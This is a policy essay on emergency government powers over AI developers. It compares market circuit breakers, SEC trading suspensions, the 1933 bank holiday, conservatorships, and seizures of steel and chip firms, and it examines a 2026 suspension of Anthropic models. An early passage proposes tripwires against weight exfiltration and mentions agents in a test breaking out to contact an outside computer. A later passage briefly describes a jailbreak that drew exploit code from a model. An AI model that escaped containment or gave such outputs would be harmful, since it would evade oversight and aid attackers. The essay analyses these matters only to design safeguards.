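A circuit breaker for AI would need a number that machines can read continuously and rises when danger does. The computing used in a training run is easy to count, but it measures the size of a model rather than what the model is doing. Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are more relevant, but developers run those tests only occasionally, and someone has to interpret the results.

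Data leaving a cluster is a better candidate for a trigger. If copying a model's weights takes about two hours, a breaker that cut the connection after 1 percent of them had left would act in little more than a minute, much faster than an official could respond. The breaker would suit machines that only store weights or train models, because they have little reason to send much data out. It would be less suitable for machines that serve customers, which send out answers all day. Another possible trigger is an attempt by agents in a closed test to contact an outside computer, which would have been relevant to the July breakout at OpenAI.

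False alarms would still be a problem. The Working Group preferred a broad index to the price of any single traded product because one burst of orders can distort a single price. In December 2020, the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 jumped from about $365 to $378 and back in under a second. An AI breaker that relied on one sensor would be similarly prone to false alarms, and an intruder or a rival who learned how to set it off could stop a developer's work at will. Requiring two independent sensors to go off would help, but the breaker would then miss some real escapes.

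Regulators can also learn from a long record of share prices. Since 1962, the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent below its previous close on only 16 days. Nobody has a comparable record of AI incidents, so nobody can say how often a given trigger would fire. Even a good record could mislead, because people behave differently once a breaker exists, as the 2017 draft points out.

Chen advises regulators not to rely on price alone and to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests a trigger based on volatility, which in its model weakens the magnet effect. Both ideas might reduce needless halts, but the more evidence a trigger takes into account, the harder it is for outsiders to predict or check. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, likewise treat the simplicity of circuit breakers as a benefit that regulators have to weigh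 against the price distortions the breakers cause.

An automatic AI breaker is therefore most plausible for a few physical events and for short periods. It could disconnect a cluster for an hour while engineers worked out what happened. An official would have to order any longer disconnection.

### A ten-day power that lasted a year

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC suspend trading in one company's shares without notice or a hearing if it believes the public interest and investor protection require it. A suspension order can now last up to ten business days. In the 1970s the limit was ten days, and the SEC extended suspensions beyond that by issuing one order after another.

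*SEC v. Sloan* (1978) ended the SEC's practice of repeatedly renewing ten-day trading suspensions. On 29 November 1973, the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, apparently because the company had put out false press releases. It renewed the suspension every ten days until 26 January 1975. On 29 April 1975, after the Canadian police began investigating whether someone had manipulated the share price, the SEC suspended trading again and issued 37 orders that kept the suspension in place until 2 May 1976.

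Samuel Sloan owned 13 of the shares and had traded many more. He challenged the first series, but by the time a court ruled, that series was over and the second had begun. The court dismissed his case on the understanding that the SEC would give him a hearing. The SEC didn't give him one, so he sued again, and later argued his own case before the Supreme Court.

The SEC first questioned whether the case was moot, since trading had resumed. The Supreme Court decided it anyway, because a ten-day order would always expire before anyone could finish litigating it, and the SEC might well suspend trading in Canadian Javelin again. Any short emergency power raises the same problem. A 14-day order against an AI developer would usually expire before an appeal, and if its expiry ended the case, appeals courts would rarely rule on what the statute allowed.

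On the main question, all nine justices ruled against the SEC. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, read ten days as the longest halt the SEC could impose for any single set of circumstances. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress had required notice and an opportunity for a hearing before any longer restriction. The ten days were meant to give the SEC time to prepare another remedy, such as an injunction. The SEC complained that injunctions took time and evidence, but it had asked for one when the first series began.

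The SEC's best argument was that it had read the law this way since 1944, and that a Senate committee knew of this reading and accepted it. Rehnquist answered that an agency can't gain a power by repeatedly exceeding its authority, and that a few lines in a committee report don't amend a statute.

Justice Brennan agreed with the result but thought the Court had been too gentle. He pointed out that one suspension had lasted 13 years. The SEC's public notices only repeated the wording of the statute, and when it finally offered Sloan a hearing, it required him to state under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong. Brennan doubted that the ruling would have any effect unless the SEC had to give reasons for each order.

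His concern applies to AI because the Court still allowed the SEC to suspend trading again if it discovered something new, such as a second fraud. The SEC's lawyer had tried to argue this, claiming three separate grounds for the second series, but Rehnquist noted that this would still leave 34 orders unexplained. An official investigating a suspended model could find new grounds far more easily, because testers who keep examining a model will keep finding faults in it, and each could justify another fortnight's suspension. A safer rule would send any second order against the same model to a judge, whether or not the facts were new.

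### The bank holiday of March 1933

Early in 1933, Americans were withdrawing cash from their banks. Financial History (2023) reports that the cash held by the public rose from about $5.4 billion in the weeks before 8 February to $7.25 billion a month later. By 3 March, President Hoover's last full day in office, banks in most states had closed or were limiting withdrawals. Hoover would not declare a national bank holiday unless his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, publicly supported it, and Roosevelt refused.

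Roosevelt then closed every bank in the country by a proclamation that took effect on 6 March. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law that gave the president wartime control over foreign exchange and gold. It was very doubtful that the law let him shut domestic banks in peacetime. Congress met on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Act the same day, approving what he had done. The House debated it for about 40 minutes, and most members had no printed copy.

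Under the Act, a bank could reopen only if officials judged it sound and gave it a licence. Banks in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve bank began reopening on 13 March, and others followed over the next two days. Officials put many of the weaker banks under conservators, who managed them temporarily. About 5,000 banks stayed closed when the holiday ended, and more than 2,000 of them never reopened. Many of those were probably insolvent already, so the holiday may have affected only when they failed.

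Depositors queued to put money back, and within two weeks they had returned more than half of the cash they had withdrawn. On 15 March the New York Stock Exchange had its largest one-day percentage rise ever. The economist Silber, in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, attributes the recovery to the Act rather than to the closure. The Act provided for emergency currency, and Roosevelt used this provision to get the Federal Reserve to back the reopened banks, in effect insuring every deposit in full. Silber finds from newspapers of the time that people understood this guarantee and so believed Roosevelt when he said on the radio that their money was safe.

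The earlier state bank closures support his explanation. They had also stopped withdrawals, but without a guarantee, and depositors whose banks were still open had good reason to withdraw their money before their governor acted. The stock market is weaker evidence, because investors may also have been expecting Roosevelt to devalue the dollar.

The bank holiday gave officials a week to change something that mattered to depositors. They also had examiners who could at least roughly tell sound banks from unsound ones. A pause in AI development would likewise need a meaningful change for officials to make and examiners who could at least roughly tell safe AI systems from unsafe ones.

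### From closed banks to gold

On 9 March, Congress approved the closure and amended the 1917 law so that the president could use its powers in any national emergency he declared. It also approved in advance the orders he would issue under that law, and let the Treasury require people to hand over their gold.

On 5 April, Roosevelt ordered Americans to deliver most of their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates to the Federal Reserve by 1 May. They could keep up to $100 in coin, as well as rare coins and gold needed for trades such as jewellery. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison. The government paid $20.67 an ounce. In January 1934, after Congress had transferred the Federal Reserve's gold to the Treasury, Roosevelt raised the price to $35. Gold that someone had handed in for $1,000 was now worth $1,693, but they had no claim to the difference.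 Americans could not freely own bullion again until 31 December 1974.

The same section of one law was the legal basis for both the bank closure, which lasted about a week, and the restriction on gold, which lasted more than forty years. The emergency that Roosevelt declared in March 1933 also stayed legally in force into the 1970s. In 1977, Congress limited that section to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for use in peacetime.

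By April the panic had passed and Congress was in session, so Roosevelt could have asked for a vote on the specific order. His defenders could reply that a public debate would have given people time to hide their gold or send it abroad, much as investors rush to sell before a halt. Fears for the dollar had probably already contributed to the run on the banks, a possibility Wigmore (1987) examines in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*

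But Roosevelt had already restricted gold exports and stopped banks from paying out gold. He could have kept those restrictions during a debate, which would have protected most of the country's reserves, though not the coins in people's homes. An official who wants a copy of a developer's weights is in a stronger position than Roosevelt was, because the weights are usually in a few known buildings and can be frozen there until a legislature or court decides.

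## Can a government control an AI developer for a time without owning it?

An order to freeze a model's weights where they are works only if someone on site carries it out. If the developer's executives ignore the order, or the company runs out of money and its security staff stop coming to work, an official may want to put someone else in charge. Governments have done this with mortgage companies, steelworks and a chipmaker, usually promising that it would be temporary.

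A conservator runs a company to preserve it and return it to its owners. A receiver takes charge of a failed company to sell it or wind it up. In a temporary seizure, the government operates particular assets, such as factories, for a stated purpose, and the owners keep their title. Nationalization transfers the title to the state.

| Form of control | Who decides | Who owns the company | What the controller may do | How it ends |
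|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatorship (Fannie Mae, 2008) | A regulator | The shareholders | Almost anything the directors and managers could do | The regulator hands the company back or puts it into receivership |
| Receivership (Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act) | Two boards and the Treasury Secretary, with a brief court review | The shareholders, until the receiver winds the company up | Sell the business and pay creditors | The company ceases to exist |
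| Temporary seizure (American steel mills, 1952) | The president, or a minister acting under a statute | The existing owners | Operate the assets for the stated purpose | The government withdraws |
| Nationalization (British Steel, 2026) | Usually the legislature | The state | Anything an owner could do | The state sells the company, if it ever does |

Only nationalization changes the owner at the outset. A statute that reserved "taking ownership" for the second tier would therefore let an official impose any other form of control overnight, including a receivership, which usually leaves the owners with nothing.

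### Who has to agree

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is an elaborate American procedure for taking over a company quickly. Congress wrote it after the 2008 financial crisis, for financial companies whose bankruptcy could bring down others. Under the U.S. Code, it works as follows:

1. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) each vote on whether to recommend a receivership. Each needs two-thirds of its serving members. They must explain why ordinary bankruptcy won't do and how likely a private rescue is.
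2. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, decides whether the company is in default or in danger of it, and whether its failure would seriously harm the financial system. The Secretary must also weigh the cost to the Treasury and document the findings.
3. If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. Otherwise the Secretary petitions a federal court in Washington under seal.
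4. The court hears the company in private and has 24 hours to rule. If it doesn't rule in time, the petition succeeds automatically.
5. The FDIC begins the liquidation at once. The company has 30 days to appeal, but no court can suspend the receivership in the meantime.

The receivership ends after three years. It can be extended by up to two years if the FDIC certifies that it needs the time, and further to finish lawsuits. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition faces up to five years in prison.

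The judge may consider only whether the Secretary had a rational basis for finding that the company was failing and that it was a financial company. Merrill (2013) told Congress that courts must in effect rubber-stamp the decision, because the judge has a day to rule on a complex dispute and must ignore five of the Secretary's seven findings. A judge who rejects the petition must let the Secretary amend and refile it immediately.

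No single official can start a Title II receivership, so it has a better initial check than the AI Kill Switch Act, which lets one Secretary decide alone. But a receivership can quickly lead to actions that nobody can undo. If a company won its appeal after a month, the FDIC might already have sold its main businesses. Congress accepted this risk because creditors can pull their money out of a failing financial company within days. An AI developer's weights don't lose their value that quickly, so the same reason rarely applies.

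A legislature could adopt the approval process in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act without requiring liquidation. It could require a technical board and a cabinet member to agree before the government appoints a conservator, and give a judge 24 hours to decide one narrow question, such as whether the developer had disobeyed an earlier order. That question suits a one-day hearing much better than whether a company is about to fail. If the judge didn't rule in time, the appointment should lapse, whereas under Title II it would take effect.

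Title II itself doesn't cover AI developers, because it generally applies only to companies that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities. An American president couldn't take temporary control of an AI developer alone either. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies still owned the mills, and Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. Truman reported this to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

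In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Black wrote that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

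President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills was easy to reverse. The companies got their mills back the day the Supreme Court ruled against him, and the workers began a strike that lasted 53 days. The seizure was still illegal because Congress had not authorized it, so a president would need a statute to appoint a conservator to run an AI company, even for a short time.

The Court had also helped to keep the seizure reversible. While it considered the case, it let Sawyer hold the mills but barred him from changing wages or conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. If he had raised wages, the companies would have found it very hard to cut them later. The order is a good model for a conservator because it left Sawyer with enough power to keep the mills open and very little else.

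### Eighteen years of temporary control

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee them for investors. In September 2008, as the housing market collapsed, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put both into conservatorship, taking over the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. The Treasury promised to cover their losses. In return it received the right to buy 79.9 percent of their ordinary shares for almost nothing, along with preferred shares that paid a 10 percent dividend.

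In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a profit sweep. Each quarter, the companies would pay the Treasury all their net worth above a small reserve that shrank every year, and nothing if they made no money. In 2013 Fannie Mae paid about $82 billion, instead of the roughly $12 billion it would have owed under the old dividend. The sweep also stopped both companies from building the capital they would need to survive without the government, so the FHFA, as conservator, had agreed to terms that made it much harder to end its own control.

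Shareholders sued, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court rejected their claim that the agency had exceeded its powers. The statute let the conservator act in the agency's interests, which the Court took to include the public's. It also barred courts from restraining a conservator who stayed within those powers. The Court separately held that the president could dismiss the agency's director at will, which gave the White House more influence over both companies. A jury later awarded shareholders $612 million on a contract claim, a small fraction of what the government had taken through the sweep. Shareholders kept their shares throughout but lost their votes and most of the profits.

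The government has since let the companies keep their earnings, although the Treasury's claim on them has also grown. The MortgagePoint's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Report Increases in Net Profits* (2026) puts Fannie Mae's net worth at $112.7 billion in March 2026. Both companies are profitable but still in conservatorship. KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) says that Bill Pulte, who became the FHFA's director in 2025, dismissed many of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both. Simon Johnson, an economist whom Pulte removed from a board, thinks this was legally dubious because federal law bars the agency's director from holding a position at either company. The agency says it was lawful.

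The Trump administration planned to sell some of the shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie* (Pascus, 2026) reports that the effort had collapsed by November 2026. *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (Delouya, 2026) quotes the Wharton professor Susan Wachter, who doubts that anyone in 2008 expected the arrangement to last 18 years. Wachter and others also warn that without an explicit government guarantee, investors would demand higher returns, which would make mortgages more expensive.

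That warning explains much of why temporary control lasts. Investors and home buyers have come to rely on the government's presence, so ending it now would hurt people who had nothing to do with the original emergency. People could come to depend on a government-run AI developer in the same way. If the conservator offered the developer's models to hospitals and the armed forces on special terms, they would have a reason to oppose giving the company back.

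### British Steel

The Chinese group Jingye bought British Steel in 2020 and later decided that its Scunthorpe works, which had the UK's last two blast furnaces, were not financially viable. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament held a special sitting and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* in a day.

The Act lets a minister give directions to a steel company in England that has stopped using certain assets or might do so. The directions can be given only to keep the assets in safe use, but they can require the company to sign contracts, appoint officers and make payments. If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything the company could do with the assets to keep them in safe use, and can enter the site by force. The company then owes the government whatever this costs. The minister can choose whether to set up a compensation scheme.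 The Act has no expiry date. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticizes the directions as "disguised legislation" that Parliament doesn't scrutinize.

In a February 2026 statement published by UK Parliament, the government promised to end the directions once it had found a solution for the site. It said the Act's purpose was partly "providing optionality", and the Act did preserve the option of keeping the blast furnaces running, which are very difficult to restart once they cool. But Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* reports that running Scunthorpe cost the government about £1.3 million a day, compared with the £700,000 a day that Jingye had said it was losing. Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China* reports that the government had provided £484 million by May 2026, nearly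 seven times what Jingye had paid for the company.

Talks with Jingye failed, and Parliament passed a nationalization act that became law on 15 July 2026. The government took ownership of British Steel the next day. An independent assessor will decide on compensation. The business minister, Peter Kyle, told reporters that Jingye might get nothing. Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reports that Jingye has begun consultations under an investment treaty.

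A supporter of the two-tier rule could count this as a success, because the government acted quickly to preserve the works and Parliament later voted on who should own them. But by the time of the vote, the government had controlled the works for 15 months and spent hundreds of millions of pounds, and the two sides had stopped trusting each other. Temporary control had made public ownership much more likely, although Parliament could still reject it.

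The wording would also be dangerous in an AI statute. A minister who can do anything with a furnace that the company could do can make steel, but the same power over a model's weights would let the minister copy them.

### The split at Nexperia

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to intervene at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese group Wingtech. No minister had invoked the act since it came into force in 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says he was concerned that the chief executive was improperly transferring technology, money and production assets to a foreign entity.

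The order was milder than the British one. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), it barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. The minister could block or reverse harmful decisions, but he didn't run the company, and the factories kept working. As written, the order is close to what a first-tier conservatorship for an AI developer would be.

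Separately, other directors of Nexperia went to a business court in Amsterdam. The court suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and placed all but one of the company's shares with a trustee. The government says it had no part in this. China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, which disrupted supplies to carmakers. On 19 November, after talks with Beijing, Karremans suspended his order, which had lasted seven weeks.

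The company had already begun to divide. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that in October 2025 the Chinese operations stopped following instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, which accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorized bank accounts. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, and the Chinese side has since found other sources of wafers for the plant. The head office is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. In August 2026 a Chinese court froze the head office's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries for three years.

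The Amsterdam court's measures were still in force in November 2026, when the court allowed the officials it had appointed to look for new investors. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and giving outside investors control of the rest, while the officials deny that they are trying to divide Nexperia. They say that Wingtech and the local managers have already separated the Chinese companies in practice. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the same month that the two sides could still reunite.

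The minister's order was only one cause of the split. The court's measures went further and lasted longer, and Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* reports that the court said the divisions had emerged after those measures. The Chinese export controls and the old management's conduct also contributed. But suspending the order didn't end the split. The Chinese operations still didn't follow instructions from Nijmegen, and they went on to find their own suppliers.

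An AI developer with staff and data centres in several countries could split in the same way. It could perhaps do so more easily, because each half could keep a complete copy of the model weights, whereas each side of Nexperia lacked something the other made.

### What a conservator could do to an AI developer

Published proposals for AI emergencies resemble conservatorship but don't specify its terms. The New Republic's proposal to take "just enough control" of AI companies doesn't define how much is enough. The Center for AI Policy's model bill, which thezvi reviewed in *RTFB*, included emergency powers to address imminent AI threats. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), complains that the Trump administration already blocks model releases on unspecified criteria. ARI proposes federal safety standards and would let the government intervene when an imminent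 threat outpaces them, subject to prompt court review. A statute based on either plan would have to specify whether intervening includes running the company.

Suppose a conservator with the FHFA's powers took over a developer for 30 days. In the first week, she has the weights copied to a government laboratory for safekeeping. In the second week, she moves half the processors to an urgent defence project, which stops the developer's main training run. In the third week, she gives an intelligence agency access to an unreleased model. Several senior researchers object and leave for a rival. She returns the company on the thirtieth day. The owners still have all their shares, but the company has lost its secrets, about three weeks of training and some of its best staff.

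To stay in the first tier, a conservator would have to do without most of the powers that the FHFA has.

| Power to deny | Why nobody could undo its use | What the conservator could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Read or copy weights and training methods | People keep what they copy or learn | Check hashes to confirm that the weights haven't changed |
| Deploy or publish a model | Users act on its outputs, and anyone can keep published weights | Keep existing services running, or suspend them |
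| Retrain or delete a model | The change may destroy the only earlier version | Make the developer save and protect checkpoints |
| Give processors to other projects | The developer can't recover the lost time | Let approved jobs continue, or pause them |
| Dismiss staff or directors | They may take other jobs | Suspend a named person's access, on full pay |
| Sell assets, issue shares or take profits | Buyers and recipients acquire rights of their own | Pay wages, rent and electricity bills |

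The conservator would also need different legal duties from the FHFA's. The statute should require her to preserve the company and address the specific danger, not serve the agency that appointed her, and it should let a court stop her if she does anything else. Her term should end after 14 days unless a judge extends it. She should not be able to change the terms on which the company regains its independence, because the profit sweep kept Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship by changing those terms.

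Limits on a conservator's powers would be hard to enforce if she held all the passwords. A safer design would require both the conservator and a senior employee of the developer to approve any transfer of the model's weights. The conservator could then block a dangerous transfer, but neither the government nor the executives could move the model alone.

### Whether the rest would be useful

Such a conservator would add almost nothing when a cooperative developer has a faulty model, because an order to suspend the model would achieve the same result with less disruption. She would also add nothing if the government itself wanted to use the model, since the limits prevent that.

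A conservator would be much more useful if the executives were the problem. If they ignored an order or began moving weights to a cluster abroad, officials could fine the company, but the weights might be gone before it paid. A conservator on the premises could withdraw the executives' access within minutes. Karremans had a similar aim at Nexperia, where he feared that the chief executive was taking the company's technology out of the country.

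A conservator would also be useful if a developer collapsed. A bankrupt company might stop paying its cloud provider and security team while its servers still held a dangerous model. At the rates given earlier, renting 16,000 GPUs for two weeks would cost about $20 million, so the conservator would need public money from the first day. She could probably manage with much less by shutting down training and paying only for storage, guards and essential services. This leaves open whether the owners should then repay the government or the government should pay them for occupying the company.

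In all these cases the conservator would depend on the developer's own engineers. An outsider can't tell whether an unfamiliar transfer is a routine backup or a theft, and she can't make staff explain it if they would rather resign. She should therefore keep existing teams in place unless they are under suspicion, and a ban on dismissals would encourage this. She would still have little power over a foreign office that decided to ignore her, as Nexperia's Chinese managers ignored the company's headquarters in Nijmegen.

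The limits would frustrate officials most when they needed to know what the model could do. A conservator who can't read the weights can't send them to a government laboratory, and the developer's engineers may be unwilling or unable to test the model properly. She could let outside testers examine it on the developer's machines, without taking a copy, and report only whether it had the suspected capability. If that wasn't enough, officials would have to ask a court or legislature for more power, but the weights wouldn't have been moved in the meantime.

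## Can a temporary order do permanent damage to an AI company?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, and customers had both back in less than three weeks. The department didn't take over the company, copy its weights or delete anything. The restriction was close to the mildest measure an official could order, so it is a useful test of whether a suspended company ends up where it would have been without the suspension.

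### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable, the version with added classifiers, went to the public, and Mythos went to a small group of partners who used it to defend software against attack.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

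Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied evidence only orally. The concern was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, whose prompts got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government's position, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, was that the jailbreak gave Fable abilities on the level of Mythos.

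Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statutory process. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

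If that is accurate, the suspension didn't keep anything dangerous from anyone. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government has never published its evidence. Anthropic says government testers agreed, both before and after the repair, that its safeguards were extremely strong. Officials might still have feared that someone would develop the bypass into something worse.

The government did not publish the order or any finding to support it, and it announced no end date. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organizations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable available again worldwide on 1 July.

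### The price of release

Fable came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It worked in over 99 percent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding, which made the model somewhat less convenient for customers who had never tried to misuse it.

The company also made commitments. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, describes them as given in exchange for the end of the licence requirement. Anthropic's own list has four:

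- Government testers get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic tells officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- Anthropic provides staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.
- Anthropic works with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

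None of these commitments ended when the temporary order did. Anthropic says that they partly continue earlier cooperation, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much it conceded. But a company that is losing sales every day has a strong reason to accept terms that officials couldn't have imposed directly. The executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorize mandatory preclearance, yet four weeks later Anthropic promised to show officials its most capable models before release.

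Even if an order is easy to lift, the agreement a company makes to get it lifted can last for years. A statute could prevent this by letting officials demand only that the company fix the danger that justified the order. Any further demand, such as access to future models, would have to go through the second tier.

The White House was also negotiating with OpenAI that month and asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to such a process as a long-term default. According to Guardian reports cited by Perez, the staggered release came on 26 June and the general release on 9 July. The request was based on voluntary agreements from 2024.

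A delay before release does less damage to customers than a later suspension, because nobody has yet built a product on the model. The delay can still use up some of a developer's lead over competitors. It is also harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to take to court.

### Customers, staff, money and a lead

Suppose a small software company builds its product on Fable. If it knows on 12 June that the model will return on 1 July, it can use Opus 4.8 for three weeks with few other changes. If nobody can say when the model will return, it may rewrite the product for a competitor's model. Once it has paid for that work, it has little reason to switch back. The damage depends on how long customers expect the order to last, which may be much longer than it actually lasts.

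In June, even close observers couldn't predict how long the order would last. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) on 16 June that Anthropic and the government would settle within 48 hours, and that the same thing would happen again six weeks later. The settlement took two weeks. Linthicum also expected foreign customers to drift towards suppliers in their own countries, although he thought Europe had no real alternative. He expected other developers to hesitate before releasing their next models. A published end date would have let Anthropic tell its customers when the order would end.

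Staff can leave for similar reasons. An engineer who can't legally access the model she is meant to improve can work on something else for three weeks, but after six months she may accept an offer from a rival. The June order locked out foreign employees in particular, so a longer one could have driven away people Anthropic needed to make the repair.

A suspension can also come just as a company is raising money. Anthropic had confidentially filed at the beginning of June to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) put its value in a recent funding round at $965 billion. A start-up with one product and two months of cash might not survive a failed funding round. Anthropic could easily wait, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's commentary on its prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

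A lost technical lead is harder to value in money. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into one index of AI capability, found that the median stay at the top of that index was about seven weeks. Fable was unavailable for more than a third that long. A seven-week suspension could use up a typical lead. The government could pay the developer for idle processors, but it couldn't give back the lost time.

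But Epoch's finding also suggests that a developer can recover from losing the lead, because the lead changes so often that the developer may have another chance at it within months. Suspending a training run is more serious than suspending a product, since it can delay every later model that builds on the same work.

### Revenue rose anyway

Anthropic's continued growth is evidence against lasting damage. Its reported revenue run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from over $47 billion in May to over $65 billion by the end of July. Reuters attributed the July figure to an unnamed source.

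The figures rule out a collapse in revenue but not lesser harm, because nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the order. If Anthropic's run rate would otherwise have reached $70 billion, the order lowered it by $5 billion even though revenue rose.

A run rate for July also leaves out sales that the company lost in June. At $50 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $2.5 billion in eighteen days. If Fable would have brought in a tenth of that, the suspension cost the company about $250 million in sales. The run rate also covers all of Anthropic's models, most of which stayed available during the suspension.

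Later accounts show slower growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and thezvi puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of about $6.9 billion. The increase from the second quarter to the third was only about $5.2 billion.

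The June order could have hurt third-quarter results, because customers who left in June would be missing from them, but thezvi offers other explanations. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and some people think demand for AI dips in the summer. Customers also disliked Fable's data rules, under which Anthropic kept their data for 30 days to help it catch jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged in its 12 June statement that this policy hurt it with customers.

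The Claude Fable ban doesn't seem to have frightened off investors. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) judged that the ban barely moved its central forecast, although it made very bad outcomes more likely until the government lifted the order. Anthropic went public about four weeks before the forecast's median date. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, and that the shares rose 17 percent on the first day. This is good evidence that a brief suspension needn't ruin a large company's funding, but it doesn't show what investors would have paid without the suspension, or if it had still been in force.

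Anthropic warns of lasting harm in its prospectus. It says that orders like the one in June could recur and could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the damage has happened.

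Better evidence would come from comparing people and companies that the order affected differently.

| Possible loss | Useful comparison | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Those who had used Fable against those who used only older models | Fable's first users may switch models more often anyway |
| Staff | Departures of foreign employees against those of American citizens | Changes in immigration rules |
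| Funding | Anthropic's share price against those of similar companies | Investors may fear that similar orders will hit all of them |
| Technical lead | The gap to rivals before and after the suspension | The government delayed OpenAI's model too |

Anthropic has most of the data for the first two comparisons. A statute could require a suspended company that wants compensation to disclose this data, and require the agency to publish a summary.

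### The Pentagon's designation

The effect of the June order is even harder to isolate because Anthropic was already in another dispute with the government. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes what followed.

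On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Anthropic's models posed a "significant supply chain risk", that no milder measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was too urgent to wait. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove the models within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because officials had relied on two statutes.

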